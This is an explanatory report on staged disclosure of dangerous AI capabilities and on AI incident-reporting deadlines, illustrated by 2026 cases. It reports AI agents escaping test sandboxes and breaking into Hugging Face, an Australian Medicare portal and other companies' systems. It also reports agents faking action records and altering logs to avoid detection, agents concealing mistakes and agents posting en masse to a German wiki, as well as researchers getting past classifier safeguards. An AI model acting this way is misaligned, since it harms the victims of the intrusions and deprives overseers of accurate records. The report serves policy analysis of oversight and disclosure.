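| 7 April | The public got the model card, and software makers heard about flaws in their own products | Selected defenders could use Mythos Preview |
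| 9 June | The public learnt of two newer versions | Everyone could use Fable 5, and some defenders Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The public learnt of a government order, but few details of the reason | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, though some defenders kept Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | The public learnt of a partial return | Some American defenders could use Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public had Anthropic's account of the dispute | Everyone could use Fable 5 again, and approved defenders Mythos 5 |

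Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners for the April release, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The company disclosed these flaws in stages too. It described some that software makers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old mistake in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. For many unpatched flaws it published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a text. Attackers can't work back from the code to the text, so the hash doesn't help them. Once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company had written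 the text by April.

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, and said it had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems.

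David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 2,000 people would together have a 33% chance of leaking a secret on the first day. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners might not have kept it out. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got hold of the model, which is conjecture. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks.

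A company can end unauthorised access to a model by changing passwords or moving the model, as long as nobody has copied the weights, but it can't take back a leaked description.

The release on 9 June added another kind of staging, which let the public use a model for ordinary work without getting its most dangerous abilities. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described that model, Fable 5, as the first of its class for general use. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Its *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, blocked most of the hacking work that Mythos 5 would do for selected defenders. Anthropic also set them to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

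#### Did the March leak change the plan?

Anthropic had probably chosen a restricted release before the leak on 26 March. It said on 7 April that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for "several weeks". If that means at least three weeks, those partners had started by 17 March.

The exposed drafts fit this account because they already included a plan to give defenders first access. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the drafts also described a slower release than usual, with access widening gradually. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying after the leak that it was "being deliberate about how we release it". This statement is weaker evidence, since a company that had just changed its plan might have said the same.

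Some details may have changed. The drafts mentioned making the model more efficient "before any general release", but in April Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The leak might have made the company more cautious, but so might the flaws the model was finding. The leak could also have hurried the announcement, though this is a guess because neither the March statement nor the April one gives the original launch date.

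#### The export-control interruption

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

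The government had learnt that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both helped test the safeguards before launch. This early access didn't protect Anthropic from a sudden order, because the Amazon report gave officials new information after the release.

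Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from that conclusion. But if it was right, the order stopped defenders from using the models and did little to limit attackers.

The order's effects depended on nationality and model version rather than on who most needed the model. About 200 organisations had access to the older Mythos Preview by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, kept their access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

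On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also made the model refuse more harmless programming requests.

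The dispute ended with Anthropic promising more advance notice. It agreed to give designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them about serious ways around those safeguards, and send them its reports on cyber threats before publication. DW describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to promises of cooperation. Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a codified review process instead of case-by-case decisions.

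### Who hears first

Early access to a model like Mythos can be very useful. By 21 April Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The US government found flaws in its own classified systems during a test with Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Organisations without access had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in their software, or look for them with weaker tools.

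Foreign governments have a particular reason to complain, because an American decision can take away access they already have, as happened to ENISA. After the export controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on when its international partners could get access to Mythos 5.

Early access can also be uneven within one government. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* relays a report that CAISI and the National Security Agency had Mythos in April and that the Treasury was seeking it. CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure and has close links to hospitals and power companies, reportedly had no access.

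JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners. A small bank may run equally vulnerable software with far fewer people to fix it. In June, banks, universities and health systems that had come to rely on Anthropic's models learned without warning that the government could have a supplier's product switched off. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argued that such organisations now have an "uncertain dependency".

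De Mooy also objected that nobody had published the criteria for choosing the organisations with approved access, of which there were about 100 by August. She thought smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate for a place. A secret list is hard to challenge, and a company left off it can't tell whether officials considered it risky or never thought of it.

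Some inequality in access is unavoidable, since every added recipient increases the risk of a leak. But giving only a few organizations early access can still help everyone else. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a village clinic that uses the browser gets the fix too, whereas a bank that repairs its private software mainly protects its own customers. Makers of widely used software therefore have a strong claim to early access. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have a more mixed claim, because early access can help them protect many customers but also gives them a commercial advantage over smaller competitors.

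Staged disclosure can also leave the public out altogether. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order on model reviews, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. She proposes keeping specific technical findings secret but publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. An attacker could not learn how to misuse a model from those figures.

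### A proposal for coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), published two years before Mythos, proposed a more orderly way to decide who hears first about a model's dual-use capabilities. A *dual-use capability*, such as finding software flaws, can do serious harm but may also help defenders. The proposal drew on 66 expert interviews and adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure from software security. A central office, the *coordinator*, would receive reports of such capabilities and pass them to people who could prepare.

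In one of its invented scenarios, which closely resembles Mythos, a company finds partway through training that its model is far better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. The process would then have the following steps, and a leak would have different consequences at each.

1. The company's testers discover the ability. In other cases the finder might be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. A leak now would come before anyone had prepared, but if it revealed only that the model existed, attackers would still lack both the model and a list of flaws.
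2. The company reports to the coordinator, which the proposal would staff with 15 people. At the illustrative rate, there is about a 9% chance that one of them would leak the report within 30 days. The report would contain test results but leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, so a rival couldn't use it to copy the model. As with the Treasury's clearinghouse, one break-in could expose many reports, since the office might handle 100 to 1,000 a year.
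3. The coordinator sends the report to a working group of agencies, which CISA would lead in this scenario. The proposal suggests that it could tell the whole group at once, for example through a mailing list. If 50 people received it, the chance that one would leak it within 30 days would be 26%. If five people at CISA read it first, the chance would be 3%.
4. CISA verifies the results and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president, while the company strengthens its security. A leak would make theft more attractive but needn't stop the testing. If the company hadn't yet secured the model, though, attackers would know what to steal before the company could protect it.
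5. Agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in infrastructure, and software makers patch them. A leaked list of unpatched flaws would do the most damage, since an attacker could use it without having the model.

In the scenario, a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, but by then its attacks have little effect. That outcome depends on how fast rivals catch up, as it did with GPT-2. On 26 June 2026, 80 days after the announcement of Project Glasswing, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6, which an anonymous source had called "Mythos-like". Defenders may therefore have much less than a year to prepare.

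O'Brien and colleagues recognised that companies might withhold reports for fear officials would leak them. For voluntary reports, they suggested written agreements under which the recipient would promise confidentiality, notify the coordinator immediately of any breach, and then investigate and repair it. Those terms would help contain a leak, but they do not specify who should tell the public or how soon.

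Project Glasswing achieved much of what the proposal intended without a central coordinator. Anthropic chose the defenders itself and could move quickly, but this left the choice largely to a company with commercial ties to many of them. A government coordinator would have no products to sell, but it might still favour its own country's organisations, as American officials did in June.

### Which stages still help after a leak

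According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders get time to prepare if attackers either don't know that the capability exists or can't use a model that has it. If the model's existence leaks, attackers learn of the capability, and only restricted access still protects defenders. That protection can last until someone steals the model or builds another like it.

Keeping technical details secret also still helps. After the March leak, attackers knew that Mythos was good at finding flaws, but not which flaws it had found. Anthropic could keep reporting flaws privately to software makers and publishing hashes of those it hadn't made public. This protection weakens once attackers know which product to search, as in the PHP case.

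After a leak, other stages lose most of their purpose. A developer gains little by hiding a model's name or general strengths once newspapers have printed them, and if it stays silent, hospitals and banks have to rely on rumours. It also cannot give chosen organisations a head start merely by telling them the model exists, though they would still benefit from using the model or receiving a list of flaws in their own systems.

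For the hospital software model, a leak on day 8 would therefore be a reason to publish a general warning, but not to release the model before 31 May.

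## Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

A developer chooses when to release a model, but may not notice an incident until weeks after it happens. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had found the break-in by mid-August and told the government in September. Deadlines for reporting incidents usually start when the developer becomes aware of a problem, so they would have covered only the time after OpenAI found the break-in.

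### What starts the clock

A reporting rule sets the event that starts the reporting window, the length of the window, who receives the report and what it must contain. News reports mostly mention the length, but the starting event can matter more.

Suppose that on 1 June, during a test, a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system. Monitoring software raises an alert on 3 June. An engineer reads it on 8 June and realises that the company's model was responsible. On 12 June the managers decide that they have to report the incident. A five-day reporting window that starts with the engineer's discovery ends on 13 June, while a 72-hour window that starts with the managers' decision ends two days later, on 15 June, even though it is shorter.

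If the alert itself started the five-day window, the report would be due on 8 June, the day the engineer first looked. But most alerts are false alarms. If the company gets 20 a month and one is real, the regulator would receive 19 false reports for each real one. If the window starts only with the managers' decision, the regulator gets no false reports, but the managers can delay the deadline by delaying the decision. Starting the window at reasonable suspicion is a compromise, though lawyers can argue afterwards about when a suspicion became reasonable.

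### What the laws and the Code require

The deadlines that people usually quote for Europe come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has not. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but gives no number of days, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

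Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that Article 55 sets limits of 15 days and, for the most severe incidents, two. The law firm BCLP likewise attributed the two-day and five-day limits to the Act. The mistake is understandable, because Article 73 of the Act does set limits of two, ten and 15 days. But that article and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) cover *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches appears only in the Code.

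The five-day limit therefore doesn't apply to Meta, although the Commission could still argue that a month was an undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

The table compares the main reporting deadlines. The European row follows the Code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

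| Rule | Starting event | Limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
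| California, imminent danger | The developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | A state office |
| OpenAI's framework | The company's review of a suspected case | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |

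The Code asks for the first report to include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer is doing in response and what it recommends the authorities do. If the developer doesn't yet have some of this information, it has to say so in the report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines for the first report don't apply in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

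California requires much less. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a short, plain statement, and notes whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may file an amended report later but doesn't have to.

#### Which events count

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on that list. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting them, but also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over other interpretations of the same terms. A developer could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that caused none of these harms was not a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for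 reporting among the questions the Code leaves open.

SB 53 is narrower still. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
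- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception

Only the last kind requires no harm. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, reads some files and leaves would usually not qualify.

The event that starts New York's 72-hour deadline changed during the law's passage. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident, or from learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, her office described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. Under the bill's wording, the engineer's discovery on 8 June in the hospital example would probably have given the company a reasonable belief, so the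 report would have been due on 11 June instead of 15 June.

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could find unreported incidents, which a deadline alone cannot reveal, by comparing a company's internal alerts with its reports.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI announced its own deadlines on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The new rules cover cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, even if the behaviour harms nobody.

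*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides when to disclose an incident. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before that investigation ends, but security, legal duties or responsible disclosure can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

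OpenAI has voluntarily committed to publishing information about incidents, but its framework does not require it to notify a regulator first. Because the information stays inside the company until publication, the framework adds no risk of leaks from outside recipients, but a government may learn of an incident from OpenAI's website.

The slowest track generally covers complex cases involving third parties. An incident in which an agent hides a mistake from OpenAI's own staff could therefore become public within six business days, while one in which an agent breaks into a hospital's system has no fixed deadline for disclosure. Some delay is reasonable because publishing how the agent got in could help others do the same before the hospital repairs its system. This doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the hospital.

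OpenAI published six cases with the framework, including some in which models concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without asking. OpenAI presented all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but the earliest happened in October 2025. OpenAI apparently took at least five months to notice that case, so the report would have been very late even with a six-day reporting window.

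### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The dates in this timeline up to early July come from Casar (2026), a letter to Sam Altman from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas.

- **26 May:** Agents first got past the barrier meant to keep them off the internet.
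- **27 June and 5 July:** OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI let the tests continue.
- **July:** The break-in at Hugging Face became public.
- **Early August:** OpenAI presented its findings at Black Hat, a security conference.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, published an outside investigation.
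- **2 September:** Casar wrote that OpenAI had failed to answer many of his questions.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the break-in a week after it happened. The Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit this case best. If the five days began when OpenAI learnt of the break-in, the company could have reported it to the AI Office twelve days after it happened and still been on time.

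The earlier alerts might have started the reporting period sooner. If the alert on 5 July had been enough to make OpenAI aware that its model was involved in a breach, a report would have been due by 10 July. But an alert about suspicious activity doesn't necessarily show that a model has attacked another company, and the Code doesn't say whether a developer counts as aware of something that only its software has detected. If unread alerts don't count, a company that leaves its alerts unread has longer to report than one that reads them promptly.

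California's reporting deadline depends on what the agents were trying to do. According to Casar, investigators found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. That resembles the deception SB 53 covers, but the state would also have to show that the tests weren't designed to provoke this behavior and that the behavior revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

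Casar asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency, and he noted that its reply named none. OpenAI may still have told one, since a company can file a confidential report without mentioning it to Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state was by then demanding information that a good incident report might have supplied.

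### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They left roughly 17,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

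Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On Monday 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived in August, OpenAI gave confidential notice and the researchers only made the matter public, but if it arrived on 5 September, the researchers' publication may have prompted it.

It is hard to say which deadline applied because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, a wiki filled with posts by AI agents doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it would be a stretch to call the posts serious harm to property. If the 15-day limit applied, and OpenAI's leaders had known for three weeks when the researchers published, the deadline had passed six days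 earlier. California's law almost certainly didn't apply, because the posts injured nobody, went to a public website and didn't deceive OpenAI.

Hennis thinks OpenAI may have filed a report that it wasn't required to file. The Code makes such reports easier to file, because its signatories recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Code also covers *near misses*, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report each one separately, but should take them into account when they assess risks and update their safety frameworks. The wiki might count as a near miss, in which case the AI Office would have heard about it later, as part of a longer document, or not at all.

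A developer can't count on a confidential period when its agents have left evidence in public. OpenAI's agents had left their messages on an open website whose edit history kept copies, so anyone could have found them while OpenAI stayed silent. One monitoring method the Code suggests is watching public forums for signs of how people use a model, which might have led OpenAI to the posts before the researchers found them.

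### The Irregular tests

Irregular is a company that AI developers pay to test how well their models can hack. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems during its tests. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet while the models were told they were in a simulation.

Irregular told the developers in late July, about two months after the break-ins, and the developers disclosed the incidents separately over the next seven weeks. In August, reporters worked out that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were connected through one testing company. Google was the last to disclose. Bloomberg reported on 18 September that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems, and Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.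 Constantin (2026) sets out this sequence in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

For the three developers that had signed the Code, the five-day reporting period, if it applied at all, would have started when Irregular told them. If Irregular told them in a call on 28 July, their reports would have been due by 2 August. Meta only had to report without undue delay. Google's public confirmation came almost seven weeks after 2 August, but this doesn't show that it broke the Code, which requires a report to the authorities, not a public statement.

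None of these deadlines apply to Irregular, a contractor, because the Code and SB 53 both put the duty to report on the developer. A contractor that learns of an incident can therefore delay reporting it without missing a deadline of its own. A developer could set one by contract, for example by requiring its testers to report any unexpected internet access within 24 hours.

The four disclosures also gave the public the wrong idea about why several models at several companies had escaped from their tests. A fault in one supplier's setup explains the pattern much better than a sudden jump in what AI could do, which is what the first reports suggested. Companies whose systems the models entered might also have struggled to find out whether they were victims of a single event. Linux distributions coordinate their announcements because one distribution's patch can expose another's users, and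 the AI developers had a similar reason to coordinate. Each early announcement gave reporters a clue about the developers that had not yet spoken, and by September the only major fact left for Google to disclose was that Gemini was involved too.

### The Commission's response

After confirming the wiki report, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that developers had to be precise about the measures they planned. Fortune reports that the Commission gave no filing date, and Hennis adds that it didn't name the article under which OpenAI had filed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met any deadline.

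By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. The Code suggests otherwise, since its signatories commit to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act and can't extend the law to activities that the Act exempts. If the lawyers are right, the European reporting deadlines could apply when a customer's agent breaks into a hospital but not when a developer's own test agent does the same.

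### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Much of this timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on those messages. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some accounts use American dates and put the break-in on 18 June.

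| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs. |
| By Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. |
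| Early September | Sam Altman meets Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who later says that Altman didn't mention it. |
| Thursday 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public. Nobody reads the email that day. |
| Friday 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| Monday 14 September | Security staff begin checking whether the flaw is real. Their chief warns other technology executives in the agency, and repairs are under way. |
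| Tuesday 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and her office's counterparts at the AI Safety Institute are informed, nine days after the email. |
| Tuesday 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. |
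| Thursday 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the break-in public. |

The details of the meeting with Marles and the contacts on 15 and 22 September come from the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to write the email. The public learned of the break-in two weeks later. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI would have missed all three, but it might not have been required to file any of the reports. New York's law wasn't yet in force, California's covers few break-ins that injure no one, and the Code's definition of a serious incident is uncertain.

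Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Even a report filed on time would have gone to authorities in Brussels or California. OpenAI could have sent a perfect report to the AI Office on 17 August, and Services Australia might still not have found out until September. For an agency that has to repair its website, the lack of a duty to notify victims is the largest gap in the existing rules.

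Shorter reporting windows would also have sped up reporting less than faster detection. Cutting a 15-day window to three days gets a report to the authorities 12 days earlier, whereas noticing the break-in in half the time would have saved 27 days.

#### The email that nobody read

OpenAI treated its own break-in much like a flaw it had found in someone else's software. Under its policy for such flaws, OpenAI prefers to email the maker's security address. Its message to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. An agency can reasonably take a few days to check an ordinary tip about a flaw, but this email also reported that somebody had already used the flaw, which called for a much faster response.

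Australia was partly at fault for the nine days that passed before senior officials knew. Staff checked the inbox once a day, the message waited almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. A developer meets a reporting deadline by sending its report, even if nobody reads it. A better rule would name a contact who is on duty at all hours, require the developer to get an acknowledgement, and set a deadline for the recipient to tell the national cybersecurity agency.

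#### Fear that OpenAI would speak first

Once senior officials knew, some of their staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. They had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had not agreed to an embargo and had promised on 16 September to publish simpler cases within six or twelve business days. Six business days from the email ended on 18 September, the day before the prime minister's office found out. A case involving a third party would normally have gone onto the slower track, which had no date the officials could rely on.

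Officials might also have leaked the news. If 50 of them knew for the last five days, the illustrative rate used earlier gives a 5% chance of a leak. OpenAI's plans were probably the greater risk, but the developer and the government could have agreed by phone when each would speak and what they would do if the news got out early.

Albanese announced the break-in two days after Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", and officials were still looking into three other government systems. He may have hurried because he feared OpenAI would announce it first. But Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) describes how he also used the case in a speech to the United Nations, which gave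 him another reason to choose that day.

The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 29 September OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). Slow detection, a slow first message and a slow response from the recipient disrupted the process in this case, without any leak or outside discovery.

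### A short report first, or a complete one later?

OpenAI said it had wanted to give Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation illustrates the case for short first reports, because a company that waits until it understands everything leaves the victim exposed. With just the address of the affected page, Services Australia could have taken the page offline, searched its own logs and fixed the flaw a month earlier, even without knowing why the agent had acted as it did.

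A short report also contains less to leak. If the first report includes only the name of the system an AI agent entered and the date, a leak would embarrass the company and draw some attackers to the system, but wouldn't reveal how to get in. A later report can describe the method once the victim has fixed the vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires reports on exploited software flaws in stages.

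Early reports also help preserve evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code has record-keeping rules because the traces of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer learns of it. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in in August only because it still had records of runs from June. A victim may delete its logs sooner, but with an early warning it would know which ones to keep.

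The main objection to short deadlines is that haste produces errors. Critics make the same argument against the four-day limit for Form 8-K. An early report may name the wrong model, blame the wrong cause or frighten people about a break-in that never happened. If a mistaken report leaks, the correction may reach far fewer readers than the original claim. Engineers who are writing a report can't spend that time stopping the agents, and a company may worry that investigators will use a hurried sentence against it years later. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't prevent an investigation into the facts the report reveals.

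The 2026 cases support part of this objection. Casar complained that the Hugging Face attack was far larger than OpenAI's initial disclosures had suggested. But waiting didn't ensure accuracy. OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days when it wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later reported that the model had accessed them.

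False reassurance is particularly harmful in a first report. An agency wrongly told that its passwords are safe may leave them in use for weeks, while a false alarm wastes the day it takes to change them. A developer that hasn't finished checking should therefore write that it doesn't yet know, rather than that it has found no evidence.

Early mistakes in a report do less harm when there are fixed dates for correcting them. The Code calls for updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, whereas California lets the developer decide whether to amend its report. In the Medicare case, a first report could have given the page, the date of the break-in and a phone number for OpenAI's security team in three sentences. By 12 August, OpenAI had all the information it needed to write them.

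## Leaks, whistleblowing and public accountability

Notification duties mostly rely on companies to report on themselves. If managers conceal an incident or a dangerous test result, an employee may be the only person able to tell anyone outside the company, and precautions against leaks may also stop that employee from speaking.

Suppose an engineer at the company with the hospital software model discovers that her managers have cut the worst test results from their letter to the regulator. She might mention the model to a friend who bets on its release date, which would be an *unauthorised leak*. She might send the missing results to California's attorney general, which would be a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. Or she might give them to a newspaper because she thinks patients are in danger. American law protects this kind of *public-interest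 disclosure* much less often.

If a whistleblower reports to the attorney general, a few more people learn the information and the notice period continues, but a newspaper story ends it. Attackers learn the same thing whether she wanted to protect patients or embarrass a boss. Her motive also makes little difference to her legal position, which depends mainly on whom she tells and what she has good reason to believe.

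### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53 gives special protection to California employees whose job is to assess or manage risk. Kodama and Chen explain that these employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The company can't use a contract to stop them. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and tell them every month what it has done in response.

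A California labour law that predates SB 53 protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a responsible manager. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so the older law also protects a salesperson who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework.

The engineer would have a good case if the shortened letter was misleading about a catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids that. But a danger that 20 patients might die would fall below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In that case, leaving results out of a voluntary letter might not break any law, and neither California rule would clearly protect her.

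In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. The AI Office takes reports through an online tool. The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if they have first told an authority and seen no suitable action within three months, or six in some cases. They can skip that step if the public faces an imminent danger.

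| Rule | Whom it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk staff in California who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Other staff, smaller dangers and disclosures to the press |
| California labour law | Any employee in California who reports a suspected breach of the law | Lawful dangers and disclosures to the press |
| EU Code of Practice | People who tell authorities about systemic risks at a company that signed | Companies that did not sign, such as Meta |
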